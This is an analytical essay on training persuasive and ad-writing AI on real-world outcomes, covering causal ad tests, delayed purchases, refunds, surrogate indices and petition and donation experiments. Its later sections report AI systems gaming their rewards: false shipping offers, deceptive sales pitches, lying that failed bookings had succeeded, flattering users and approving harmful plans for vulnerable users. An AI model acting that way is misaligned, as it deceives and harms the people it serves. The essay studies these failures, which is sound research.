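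Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity* that Matz and colleagues had not assigned people to ads at random. Facebook's delivery system decided which members of each audience saw each ad. The extraverts who saw the lively ad may therefore have differed from those who saw the quiet one, and that difference may have produced some of the extra purchases. Matz and colleagues replied the same year that Facebook's optimisation was "highly unlikely" to explain their results.

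The pattern of the results partly supports the reply. If the delivery system had simply shown the lively ad to keener shoppers, that ad should have done better with both audiences. To produce the reported pattern without an effect of personality, the system would have had to show the lively ad to keener shoppers among extraverts and the quiet ad to keener shoppers among introverts. It might well have done so if extraverts really did respond better to the lively ad and the system learned from their early clicks, but then delivery would have exaggerated a real effect.

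Suppose keen shoppers are five times as likely to buy as other people. For delivery alone to produce 50% more purchases, they would have to make up about 65% of the people who saw the matching ad and 35% of those who saw the other. That imbalance is far greater than the one needed to produce a 6.7% difference in clicks. Delivery therefore seems more likely to account for part of the reported effect than for all of it, but totals of clicks and purchases can't show how large a part. Personalisation added little in the UK experiments, which did assign people at random but tested political conversations, not beauty ads.

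Both sides could have settled their disagreement with a design in which the system first chose the person and then drew the ad at random, so that each ad reached the same mix of people. Email marketers can do this themselves, but on a social network only the platform can.

### What platforms now offer

Platforms have been able to measure incremental effects for years. Facebook was running free lift tests for qualifying advertisers in 2015. Many advertisers still don't use them, partly because a control group means not advertising to people who might buy. Gordon and colleagues also mention pressure inside companies to reach as many people as possible. On many platforms, such tests are difficult or impossible to run.

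Incrementality tests became easier to get in 2025, when Google cut its minimum spending for them to $5,000. At $10 per thousand impressions, that buys 500,000 impressions, which would produce about 310 purchases at the rate assumed in the earlier example. With a control group of the same size, the test could reliably detect an increase in purchases of about 23% or more. The typical increase in the Facebook experiments was 5%, which takes at least 6,400 purchases per group to detect. A small advertiser will therefore often get an inconclusive result.

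In April 2025, Meta also began offering a setting called incremental attribution, which makes the delivery system look for people whose purchases Meta's models predict the ad will cause, instead of people who will buy after seeing it. This could change who sees the ad in the first worked example, where the targeted people buy at 1.0% with the ad and 0.9% without it. Suppose the ad would raise the purchase rate among the others from 0.2% to 0.5%. A system that looks for buyers will keep choosing the targeted group, although the same number of impressions would produce three times as many extra sales among the others.

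To predict which purchases an ad will cause, a model needs data from randomised holdouts to learn from, and more to check its predictions. Laboratories would struggle to match the amount of such data that large platforms can collect. The 663 Facebook experiments alone randomly assigned users and tracked their real purchases and other actions, producing about 7.9 billion observations, each of one user in one experiment.

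A platform could use such experiments to train a model that writes ads. It wouldn't need an ad-free group to compare two texts, as long as it chose the person first and then chose the text at random. But none of the ad-writing models from Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba or Baidu was trained on purchases that a randomised test had shown the ad caused.

### Finding willing people and changing unwilling ones

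Even a purchase that an ad caused may involve little persuasion. If someone needs an umbrella and an ad tells her that a shop round the corner sells them, the ad has caused a sale without changing what she wants. Getting her to buy an umbrella she had decided against would be much closer to what people worry about in persuasive AI. In *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, Lewis, Rao and Reiley welcome a shift in advertising from asking "who to hit" to asking "what do I get". A platform can improve its results a good deal by getting better at choosing who sees an ad.

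One clear example is Meta's Adaptive Ranking Model, which helps decide which ads to show to whom but doesn't write them. According to a 2026 Meta engineering post, the model raised conversions by 3% and the click-through rate by 5% "for targeted users" after its launch on Instagram in late 2025. Meta credits it with a deeper understanding of people's interests and intentions, so the gain comes from showing people ads that suit them better.

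The post doesn't report whether the ads caused the extra conversions. If the model has become better at spotting people who are about to buy an umbrella, it will show them more umbrella ads, and recorded conversions will rise even if shops sell no more umbrellas. The gain may also be entirely real, since better matching can show people products they would never have heard of otherwise. In neither case has a message become more persuasive. The 5% rise in clicks is close to AdLlama's 6.7%, so an improvement of that size doesn't require better writing.

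Meta assigned advertisers at random in AdLlama's ten-week test, so the gain in clicks is causal, and biases in the training data can't explain it. Jiang and colleagues also found that AdLlama increased clicks per advertiser without clearly changing the number of impressions.

The test can't show how AdLlama raised the click-through rate. Its texts may have interested people who would have scrolled past the older model's texts. They may also have led the delivery system to show the ads to people who click a lot, which a reward model trained on data shaped by divergent delivery would encourage. Randomly assigning advertisers can't distinguish between these explanations, because the delivery system chose who saw each advertiser's texts.

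Frequent clickers see a limited number of ads, so if AdLlama's texts got more of those impressions, other advertisers must have lost them. Some of that gain would disappear once every advertiser used the model. A gain from better writing would be more likely to last, although advertisers would still be competing for people's time and money.

A message that causes more clicks doesn't necessarily cause more sales. In one of the 15 campaigns that Gordon and colleagues studied, 0.123% of the test group visited a particular page on the advertiser's site, about eleven times the control group's 0.011%. Purchases were 1.0% higher in the test group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

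Meta could measure how much of AdLlama's gain comes from the writing. Its delivery system would choose a person for an ad without knowing which text would appear, and Meta would then randomly show that person a text by AdLlama or one by the older model. Any reliable difference in clicks would have to come from the text. Meta has not published such a test.

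## Choosing what to reward: clicks, delayed purchases or long-run value

A platform that trains a persuasive model has to choose which outcome to reward. It sees clicks on an umbrella ad within seconds, purchases over hours or weeks, product returns later still, and repeat purchases after months. The shop cares most about the later outcomes because it makes its money from people who keep what they buy and buy again. But each later outcome happens to fewer people and depends more on things other than the ad, such as whether the umbrella leaks.

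### Clicks that may still become purchases

Someone who clicked on an ad yesterday and hasn't bought anything may still buy later, but a model trained on today's log would count that click as a failure. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed a correction for ads whose conversions can come up to a month after the click. It uses one model to predict whether a person will ever buy and another to predict how long a buyer will take.

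The delay model assumes that people who are going to buy, but haven't yet, are equally likely to do so on any given day. Let p be the probability that someone who clicks will eventually buy, and let λ be one divided by the average delay. The probability that the platform has seen a purchase by time t is then:

p × (1 − e^(−λt))

Suppose 2% of people who click eventually buy, after four days on average, so λ is 0.25 per day. One day after the click, the platform has recorded 22% of the eventual purchases, and the measured purchase rate is 0.44%. After two weeks it has recorded 97%, and the rate is 1.94%. If the shop compares yesterday's clicks on a new text with two-week-old clicks on an old one, the new text will seem to sell less than a quarter as well as the old one, even if both are equally good.

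Chapelle's approach avoids this by assigning a probability of 1 − p + pe^(−λt) to a click without a purchase, which covers both people who will never buy and people who will buy later. In the example, someone who hasn't bought after a day still has a 1.6% chance of buying, which is close to the original 2%, so the model learns very little from the click. After two weeks the chance is 0.06%, and the model can treat the click as a failure.

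This removes the bias but leaves more random error. If 10,000 people clicked yesterday, about 44 of an expected 200 buyers will have bought by now. Dividing the observed purchase rate by 22% gives the right rate on average, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Waiting for all 200 purchases would halve that error.

Real delays are less regular than the formula implies. Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, examined public logs from Criteo, an advertising company. They found that 30% of conversions came within an hour of the click, half came after more than a day, and 13% came after more than two weeks. No single value of λ fits these figures. If half the buyers bought on the first day and half of those remaining bought each day after that, only about 0.006% would be left after two weeks.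 Letting λ vary between ads helps, because some campaigns have much longer delays than others, but the delays also follow a daily cycle that the formula does not capture.

Delays also depend on the advertiser and on what it counts as a conversion. In *MTL-MHOL*, the longest delays for two advertisers were about 18 and 22 hours, but Google tells advertisers in *Find out how long it takes for your customers to convert* that conversions can appear up to 90 days after the click. Anyone judging a platform's purchase data therefore needs to know how long the platform waits for a purchase before it counts a click as a failure.

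*Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) estimates that after 12 hours, the Criteo logs contain a little under half of the information about which clicks will lead to a purchase, and that after 30 days, they contain nearly all of it.

The best current corrections recover much of what a short wait loses. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company that sells ads. The system checks each click after a short wait and treats the purchase rate at that point as the 30-day rate multiplied by the share of purchases that have already arrived. It learns that share from late purchases, with an adjustment for changes in traffic. Without the adjustment, a campaign that began three days ago would seem to have only fast buyers, because no one could have taken longer than three days to buy.

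On the Criteo logs, a model trained on early labels that were never corrected ranked a buyer above a non-buyer 83.5% of the time. The figure was 84.3% for a model trained on labels that included every eventual purchase, and 84.1% for the Kuaishou system. In an eight-day live test, the Kuaishou system raised conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9% over an existing system that already corrected for delay. The researchers calculated the live results once every click in the test was at least 30 days old.

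These corrections matter most to systems that set ad prices from hour to hour. A company that trains a model to write ads can use last year's records, which already include nearly all the resulting purchases. The company may miss recent trends, but a month's delay is not a serious obstacle to learning which wording leads people to buy.

### How a short wait favours urgent messages

Delay does more damage if the wording affects how fast people buy. Suppose the umbrella shop tests a text that says "Sale ends tonight" against one that explains its ten-year guarantee. Of the people who click on the urgent text, 2.0% buy, after one day on average. Of those who click on the guarantee text, 2.2% buy, after five days on average.

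| Time since the click | Purchases with the urgent text | Purchases with the guarantee text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.26% | 0.40% |
| 7 days | 2.00% | 1.66% |
| 14 days | 2.00% | 2.07% |
| Eventually | 2.00% | 2.20% |

The guarantee text overtakes the urgency text only after 12 days. A reward model trained on purchases made within a week would therefore give the urgency text a higher score, no matter how much data the log contained.

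A correction for delay fixes this only if it accounts for the wording. Li and colleagues estimate delays for groups of clicks that share features such as device, industry and type of conversion, which is reasonable for predicting sales. But if both umbrella texts fell into the same group, both would get the same correction, and after a day the urgent text would still seem three times as good. A developer who wants to reward text for sales should either wait longer or estimate the delay separately for different kinds of text.

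### Purchases that never reach the log

Privacy rules and browser settings prevent the platform from connecting some purchases with the clicks that preceded them. Since 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Apple's Safari browser also blocks the cookies that outside companies use to follow people between sites. Google had planned to remove these cookies from Chrome, but said in 2025 that it would keep them. In the EU and the UK, websites need consent for advertising cookies.

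A shopping site such as Taobao therefore loses little, since people click and pay on the same site. A social network that sends people to an outside shop loses more, because it depends on the shop to report the sale and on being able to match the buyer to a user.

A purchase that the platform can't link to a click looks the same in the data as a decision not to buy. If the platform loses the same share of purchases for every text, the ranking of the texts doesn't change, although the data becomes noisier. Otherwise the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the platform can link 90% of purchases by Android users but only 50% of those by iPhone users, and two texts both have a true purchase rate of 2%. If 60% of the people who click on text A have iPhones, compared with 40% for text B, the recorded rates will be 1.32% and 1.48%. Text B will appear to sell 12% better only because the platform can link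 more of its purchases. Ad companies can estimate the missing sales from the people they can track, but this works only if the people they can't track behave similarly.

### Predicting the long run from early signs

If the shop wants loyal customers, the platform could reward the total that each person spends over the following year. Old records would supply the data without a further wait. But this total is noisy, because people also spend for reasons unrelated to the ad. In Lewis and Rao's example of a retail campaign, a test needs about 735,000 people per group to show that the ads increased sales. If the shop counted purchases over a period 26 times as long, the variance in spending would be 26 times as large, and the test would need about 19 million people per group. This assumes that the ads have no further effect in the longer period and that spending in each part of it is independent.

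Companies therefore look for early measures that predict long-run outcomes. Economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang formalised this in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). Their method combines data from an experiment that recorded only early outcomes with data on people whose early and late outcomes are both known. The researcher uses the second dataset to model how early outcomes predict the late one, then applies that model to everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-run effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

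The economists tried this on a job-training experiment in California. Employment data from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with a smaller standard error than the full nine years of data gave.

The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the early measures capture everything about the treatment that affects the late outcome. Among people with the same early results, the late outcome must not depend on who received the treatment. The relationship between early and late outcomes must also be the same in both sets of data.

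Suppose a company sells meal kits by subscription. In the past, customers who renewed after the first month spent an average of £200 over the next year, and those who didn't spent £20. With the company's current text, 30% of new customers renew, so the company predicts that each new customer will spend £74 on average. It then tries a new text with less about automatic renewal, and 40% renew, which raises the prediction to £92. But some of them renewed only because they forgot to cancel, and they leave angrily when they notice the charge. If customers who renew after seeing the new text spend only £100 on average, the actual figure is £52 per customer, which is £22 less than with the old text rather than the predicted £18 more.

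Surrogacy can also fail without any deception. Keen cooks may be more likely to renew and to spend a lot afterwards. An ad that persuades a less keen customer to renew does not make him a keen cook, so the records overstate what his renewal is worth.

Adding early measures, such as complaints or how often people open the app, makes the assumption more plausible, but training can weaken it. An index that works well for texts people wrote in the past may fail for a model that has learned to raise the index by other means, much as AdLlama's reward scores kept rising while its ads got worse. A company that uses an index as a reward has to keep checking it against long-run outcomes for the model's new texts.

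### What Google learned about ads that people ignore

Google has run such long-term checks, though not to train a model that writes ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes Google's experiments on whether people learn to ignore the ads next to search results, an effect called ads blindness. The paper also reports the opposite effect, ads sightedness, in which good ads make people more willing to click on ads in general.

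Running an ordinary A/B test for months doesn't isolate this learning. If version B shows more ads than version A, the difference in clicks combines the direct effect of the extra ads with any change in people's habits. The direct effect varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and this variation can be larger than the change in habits.

The researchers solved this by giving both groups version A after the test ended. Both groups then saw the same system, so any difference in how often they clicked had to come from their earlier experience. This method works well but gives no results until the test is over, which can take months.

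They therefore added a second comparison. Each day, they randomly chose a new set of people to see version B for that day only. These people had spent nearly all their time with version A, so their habits came from A. Comparing them with people who had seen B every day showed how habits were changing while the test was still running. (Google tracked browsers by their cookies, so "people" here really means browsers.)

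In tests of ten changes to the ad system, people's willingness to click moved gradually to a new level and settled there, roughly following the same kind of exponential curve as in Chapelle's delay model. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on these tests, attributes the shifts to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on. Quality includes the ad's relevance and how good its landing page is.

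A short test can mislead. Suppose extra ads immediately raise clicks by 5%, but people gradually learn to ignore ads, which eventually lowers clicks by 8% of their original level. If this learning follows an exponential curve with a time constant of 60 days, clicks will still be up about 3.3% at the end of a two-week test. The gain will disappear after about 59 days, and clicks will eventually settle 3% below their original level.

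Google acted on its results in 2011 by changing the auction that selects and ranks search ads to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. The evidence comes from Google's own staff, but it shows that a platform can give up short-term clicks when it expects to earn more later.

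The researchers also built a model that predicts long-run effects from short-term measures, so that Google didn't need a long study for every decision. It resembles a surrogate index, except that it learned from experiments on whole groups of people, which avoids the problem of keen customers. Each long study usually took about three months and produced a single data point, so even Google had only what the researchers call "extremely small data" to train the model. They found that the model could predict the effects of many changes to the ad system, but changes to page design were much harder to understand.

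This weakens the claim that platforms have an unmatched signal. Google's billions of searches made each study precise, but they didn't increase the number of changes it had tracked for three months. A reward model for ad text would need long-run results for thousands of texts, and splitting the traffic among more texts makes each result less precise.

Google's long-run objective is still commercial. It protects people's willingness to click on ads, which depends on whether past ads satisfied them. It would penalise an ad that annoyed people, but not one that persuaded them of something false without their noticing.

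### What models learn from immediate rewards

Microsoft's ad-writing model, which made false offers of free shipping, learned from predicted clicks. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether a reward for sales has a similar effect. In its sales task, language models wrote pitches from product descriptions, and other language models played the customers. Training then made pitches like the winning ones more likely. In the main results, simulated sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In an election task, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%.

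No real person bought anything or voted. The simulated customers judged only the pitch and never received the product, so they couldn't be disappointed with it. This makes the experiment a reasonable model of a reward that ends at the sale, but it can't show how often a real shop's model would deceive. It also doesn't establish that the deceptive claims produced the extra sales. Those sales may have come from livelier writing that happened to be less accurate.

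Developers can also reward approval instead of sales. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) describes a study with Marcus Williams and others that trained language models to get a thumbs-up from users. The researchers generated conversations, trained the model to produce more like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, and repeated this several times. The users were again simulated, by either Llama or GPT-4.

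In one setting, the model booked restaurants and tickets for users who couldn't see whether the booking had succeeded. It learned to tell them that failed bookings had gone through. In another setting, the model acted as a therapist. Some simulated users gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them to grow, and others when it approved of whatever they wanted to do. The model learned to approve of harmful plans, including one user's idea of stealing money to buy lottery tickets.

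The model did this even when only 2% of the users rewarded such approval. It treated the other 98% about as well as it had before training, because it had learned to recognise the vulnerable users from descriptions of their character. The researchers had made the two groups detectably different, and real people may be harder to tell apart. But a platform's records contain far more about each person than those descriptions did. An average can also hide the harm, and a reviewer who read 200 randomly chosen conversations would find only about four with a vulnerable user.

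The researchers tried to prevent this by having another language model remove manipulative conversations from the training data. This reduced the harm somewhat in the therapy setting but made little difference in the booking setting. The booking model stopped telling obvious lies and instead discouraged people from booking at all. It told one user who wanted tickets for an international film festival that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring.

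On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

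Before the release, OpenAI A/B tested the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the A/B results. Live tests like this may miss flaws in a reward, because if users prefer flattery in the moment, a test of their immediate preferences will favour it too.

The case is limited as evidence about platforms. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings. People may also choose more carefully when they buy something than when they give a thumbs-up, because a purchase costs money. But the case shows that a company can train on the reactions of real users, test the result on real users and still release a model that it has to withdraw within days.

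Laboratory rewards have the same weakness. The reward model in the UK experiments learned from opinions that paid participants gave immediately after a conversation, and training with it made the open models slightly less accurate. A survey taken weeks later would be a better reward if inaccurate arguments become less persuasive over time, but participants would still have to discover that a claim was false.

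### When refunds and complaints reach the training data

A model trained on enough real outcomes might learn to be honest, because people who feel cheated ask for refunds, complain and stop buying. This is the best argument for using real purchases rather than simulated ones, but it depends on whether the company connects those later events to the message and waits long enough to count them.

For refunds, many systems don't. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, point out that shopping sites commonly rank products by their conversion rate, which counts a sale as a success even if the buyer sends the product back. Their alternative is the net conversion rate, the probability that somebody who clicks will buy and not ask for a refund:

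net conversion rate = conversion rate × (1 − refund rate)

The researchers, several of whom work at Taobao, released what they describe as the first large public dataset for predicting this rate continuously. An earlier system included refunds but updated its model only once a day.

Late refunds cause the opposite error from late purchases, which look like failures until they happen. A sale that is later refunded looks like a success at first, and a model trained before the refund will have learned from it as if the buyer had been happy.

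Luo and colleagues' system waits briefly after each purchase to see whether a refund follows. If none does, it treats the purchase as kept, then corrects the model if a refund arrives later. Its predictions were best when the wait was no longer than about 14 minutes. Most refunds in the data came quickly, and the researchers argue that a short wait gives the model cleaner labels. But refunds can come weeks after a purchase. When the researchers calculated hourly rates from the same data, they followed buyers for only six days, so a later refund would not have counted.

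Items with higher conversion rates generally had lower refund rates, which suggests that most products that sell well do so because people like them. But refunds became more common again among items with the very highest conversion rates. The researchers don't establish why, though misleading descriptions or the type of product could be reasons.

Even when refunds reach the training data, they penalise deception only if enough disappointed buyers ask for one. Suppose an honest text sells 100 umbrellas, of which buyers return 5, while an exaggerated text sells 120 but disappoints 30 buyers. If all 30 return their umbrellas, the exaggerated text leads to 90 kept purchases and the honest text to 95, so training favours the honest text. If only half do, the exaggerated text leads to 105 kept purchases, and training favours it instead. Refunds will therefore discourage exaggeration less for a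 cheap product that is a nuisance to post back than for an expensive one with free returns.

Complaints are harder to use because they often go to a customer service department that doesn't know which text the customer saw. In the GPT-4o case, complaints led OpenAI's staff to withdraw the update. This protected users, but it depended on staff judgement after the release, not on the reward.

The loss of customers takes the longest to appear and is the hardest effect to trace to a particular message. Someone who stops visiting a shop may have seen fifty of its ads in the past year, and any of them, or none, could be responsible. A company can measure the effect by randomly assigning people to different styles of ad for several months, as Google did with its search ads, but this measures the effect of each style rather than each individual text.

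The cost of a misleading ad may also fall on somebody else. A platform that charges per click earns the same from a click on a misleading ad as from a click on an honest one, and the shop pays for the refund. If the ad makes people trust all ads a little less, every other advertiser on the platform loses a little too. No single advertiser has much reason to prevent this, but the platform does, which is why Google put the long-term effect of each ad into its auction. An outside company that sells an ad-writing tool has less reason to prevent it, unless its customers pay for long-run results.

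Some false claims never reduce repeat purchases, because buyers can't check them. A buyer soon finds out that an umbrella leaks, but can't tell whether a vitamin pill prevented a cold. If an ad exaggerates what the pill does, satisfied customers may keep buying it for years, and a model trained on those repeat purchases would learn that the exaggeration works.

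## Checking whether action reflects lasting belief

The strongest evidence for training persuasive AI on actions instead of opinions comes from a laboratory. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models talk with 14,779 UK adults about causes such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the welfare of pigs. They measured participants' opinions of a real petition and whether participants signed it. They found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures, so a developer can't assume that training on survey answers will lead to action.

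### Signatures and opinions

The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants and combined five AI models with three kinds of instruction, making 15 conditions. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. People who had a persuasive conversation were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition than the control group. They also gave 8p more of a cash bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and were 11.3 points more likely to leave money with that organisation when they could redirect it to another charity.

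The second experiment, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants and compared eight persuasion strategies. Signing rose by 19.7 points on average.

For each condition, the researchers compared the effect on support for the petition with the effect on signing it. A correlation of 1 would mean the two effects rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions and 0.18 across the eight strategies, neither distinguishable from zero.

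Giving facts and evidence about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support, as it was in the 2025 UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But in the second petition experiment, it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments increased it by 20.6. A model that could mix all the strategies did best, with an increase of 23.7 points.

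Participants also rated how much they had learned. Conditions with higher ratings had larger effects on support, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between ratings and effects on signing were −0.15 and −0.16, again indistinguishable from zero.

A system trained on survey answers could therefore learn to pack its replies with facts about the issue. Survey results would keep improving while the number of signatures stayed the same or fell, and a developer who measured only opinions would not notice.

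### How much the missing correlation proves

The first experiment had 15 conditions and the second had eight, too few to estimate a correlation well. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. If the true correlation is the same in both, combining them narrows the interval to roughly −0.37 to 0.51. The data make a strong correlation between opinion and action unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

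Random error in each condition's result also pushes the correlation towards zero. The first experiment had about 430 people per condition, so chance could easily move a condition's signing rate by two percentage points. The second had about 1,000 people per strategy. Its reported test statistic for differences in signing between the eight strategies was 22.4, and it would average 7 if all eight were equally effective. This suggests that about two-thirds of the variation between strategies was real, so noise alone is unlikely to have hidden a strong relationship in that experiment.

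The strategies also differed much less in their effects on signing than on support. The best and worst were 7.5 points apart on signing, while effects on support ranged from almost nothing to a quarter of a standard deviation. Choosing a strategy by survey therefore does limited harm. A developer who picked facts about the issue would still get 16.2 extra signatures per hundred people, about two-thirds of what the best strategy achieved. The true gap may be smaller, since the top result of eight is probably partly luck. In the first experiment, facts about the issue did about as well as the other instructions, raising signing by 12 points compared with 13 for the others.

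Signing a petition takes only a minute and an email address, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to harder decisions such as vaccination or a change of diet. Visitors to a real petition site, unlike paid participants, may also read a few lines and leave. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* examines 1.5 million petitions from Change.org, which had added an AI writing tool. It compares changes in petitions where the tool was available with changes where it wasn't. The tool altered the wording and made petitions more alike, but it didn't improve their outcomes. Because the tool only helped people write a page of text and wasn't trained on signatures, the study doesn't test the value of training on outcome data. It does suggest that a seven-minute conversation can have effects beyond those of better writing on a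 page.

### Mobilising supporters and changing minds

The petition experiments also show a weakness in training on actions. The effects on signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while the effects on opinion came mostly from people who didn't. The researchers checked whether this was only because supporters' ratings had little room to rise, and concluded it wasn't. Political scientists distinguish mobilisation, which gets people to act on a view they already hold, from persuasion in the narrower sense of changing the view.

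Suppose an AI talks with 1,000 people, of whom 400 already support a petition. One version reminds supporters why they care and asks them to sign now. Their signing rate rises from 30% to 55%, and none of the other 600 people change their minds. A second version argues with those 600 and wins over 90 of them, of whom 18 sign.

| Version | Extra signatures | Minds changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts supporters to act | 100 | 0 |
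| Argues with everyone else | 18 | 90 |

A model trained on signatures will learn to behave like the first version, and a model trained on surveys like the second. The organisation running the petition would prefer the first, but someone worried about AI changing what people believe should pay more attention to the second, which would rank as a failure if judged by signatures.

Purchases have the same ambiguity. A model trained on sales to people who already wanted an umbrella may learn little about convincing people who don't want one, even if the ad caused every sale. Mobilisation can still have serious consequences, since which side's supporters vote can decide an election.

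The experiments also weaken the claim about platforms by showing that a laboratory can collect behavioural data at a reasonable price. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average and participants earned about £12 an hour, so 17,950 conversations cost about £25,000 in participants' pay. By the sample-size rule, detecting the 7.5-point gap between the best and worst strategies takes at most about 700 people per strategy. A laboratory could train a reward model on signatures or donations instead of ratings, but it can't easily reproduce the moment when someone busy with something else decides whether to respond.

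### How far actions usually follow intentions

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which a treatment had strengthened people's intention to do something. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average person in the treatment group ranked above 75% of the control group on intention but only 64% on behaviour.

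Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, reach a similar conclusion from a wider review. Across 426 studies, people's attitudes had a correlation of 0.30 with their later behaviour. Once researchers accounted for past behaviour, the correlation with changes in behaviour was 0.14. The corresponding correlations for intentions were higher, at 0.42 and 0.22.

How pleasant or boring people find an activity predicts changes in their behaviour better than whether they think it is useful or healthy. This may help explain why facts about an issue raised support for petitions more than they raised signing. Learning that a policy would work can make someone rate it higher without making them any keener to fill in a form.

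These findings are consistent with the petition experiments, in which the AI raised both support and signing on average. A survey can give a fair idea of whether a chatbot will influence behaviour at all. But the reply that does better in a survey may not be the one that gets more signatures, and training depends on knowing which reply works better.

The relationship also varies by subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked with the model, which had a hidden goal, and others read cards that favoured one side. Everyone then had a chance to act, sometimes at the cost of part of a bonus.

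| Subject | Did the AI change beliefs more than the cards? | Did it change actions more? |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | More interest in signing a petition, no clear difference in donations |
| Investment | Yes | More people invested their bonus, no clear difference in requests for financial advice |
| Food supplements | Only with instructions to use manipulative techniques | No clear difference in trial purchases or requests for health advice |

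A developer who tested only investments might conclude that beliefs and spending change together, while one who tested only supplements might conclude the opposite. Some of the difference between topics may come from the tasks, since staking a bonus on an investment that might double is more tempting than giving it up for a few days of pills. Still, developers can't assume that a reward model trained on opinions about one topic will predict actions on another.

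### What happened when experts competed with AI

In a 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested professional persuaders, measuring both opinions and donations. They hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations. On political issues, the canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI moved it 5.9 points further.

In the donation experiment, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, each tried to raise money for the charity in typed conversations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3p, while the canvassers increased it by 6.6p. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but more of its advantage came from donors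 giving larger amounts.

The canvassers had spent years seeing which conversations ended in a donation, which resembles training on an outcome log. The researchers instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because that strategy had done well in the petition experiments. So a laboratory finding about petitions helped them design a successful appeal for donations. The appeal's success also suggests that facts about what an action achieves can move people to take it. But the researchers tested no other instruction, so it isn't clear how much this one helped.

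The result is limited evidence about outcome data because the canvassers had learned to talk to people in the street, and here they typed to strangers, more slowly than a machine. A language model trained on the canvassers' conversations, 10,000 from each, might have done better than both the canvassers and the machine.

The researchers also gave 43 of the elite debaters two four-hour feedback sessions, in which they could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect on opinion rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Each had only about 20 earlier conversations to learn from, too few to average out the noise in single ratings.

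Choosing people by their results seemed to work better than coaching them. In a separate tournament of 9,475 conversations, 1,154 ordinary participants competed. The top performers later moved opinion by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for people picked at random. Practice and higher pay may explain some of that difference.

### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a follow-up survey and invited everyone whom the debaters, canvassers, other participants or AI had tried to persuade. About 69% of the people from the opinion experiments answered, most of them ten months after their conversation. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation and decided again how much to give.

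| Measure | Just after the conversation | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on opinion | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders' effect on opinion | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, within the range of chance |
| AI's lead over canvassers in donations | 14.7p | 1.4p, within the range of chance |

About 14% of the AI's effect on opinion remained at follow-up. The confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the lasting effect could be anywhere from tiny to a quarter of the original. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but they analysed it with the same statistical models as before. Participants returned at similar rates whether their persuader was an AI or a human, so uneven drop-out is unlikely to explain the difference between AI and human persuaders.

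Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness or inattention can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. This argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that lasted. The other 11 points may have been real changes of mind that wore off, or answers that never reflected a belief, and the follow-up can't show which.

Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the second donation. The control group started with only 341 people, so the follow-up could have missed an effect of a few pence. The AI's lead over the canvassers, which didn't depend on the control group, had clearly shrunk.

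How much lasting belief matters depends on what the persuader wants. Save the Children keeps the first donation even if the donor later forgets why she gave it, and a shop keeps the price of an umbrella unless the customer returns it. When the goal is a single, immediate action like these, success can be measured well by the payment, which platforms record automatically. When the goal is a vote next spring or a purchase next year, the belief has to last until then.

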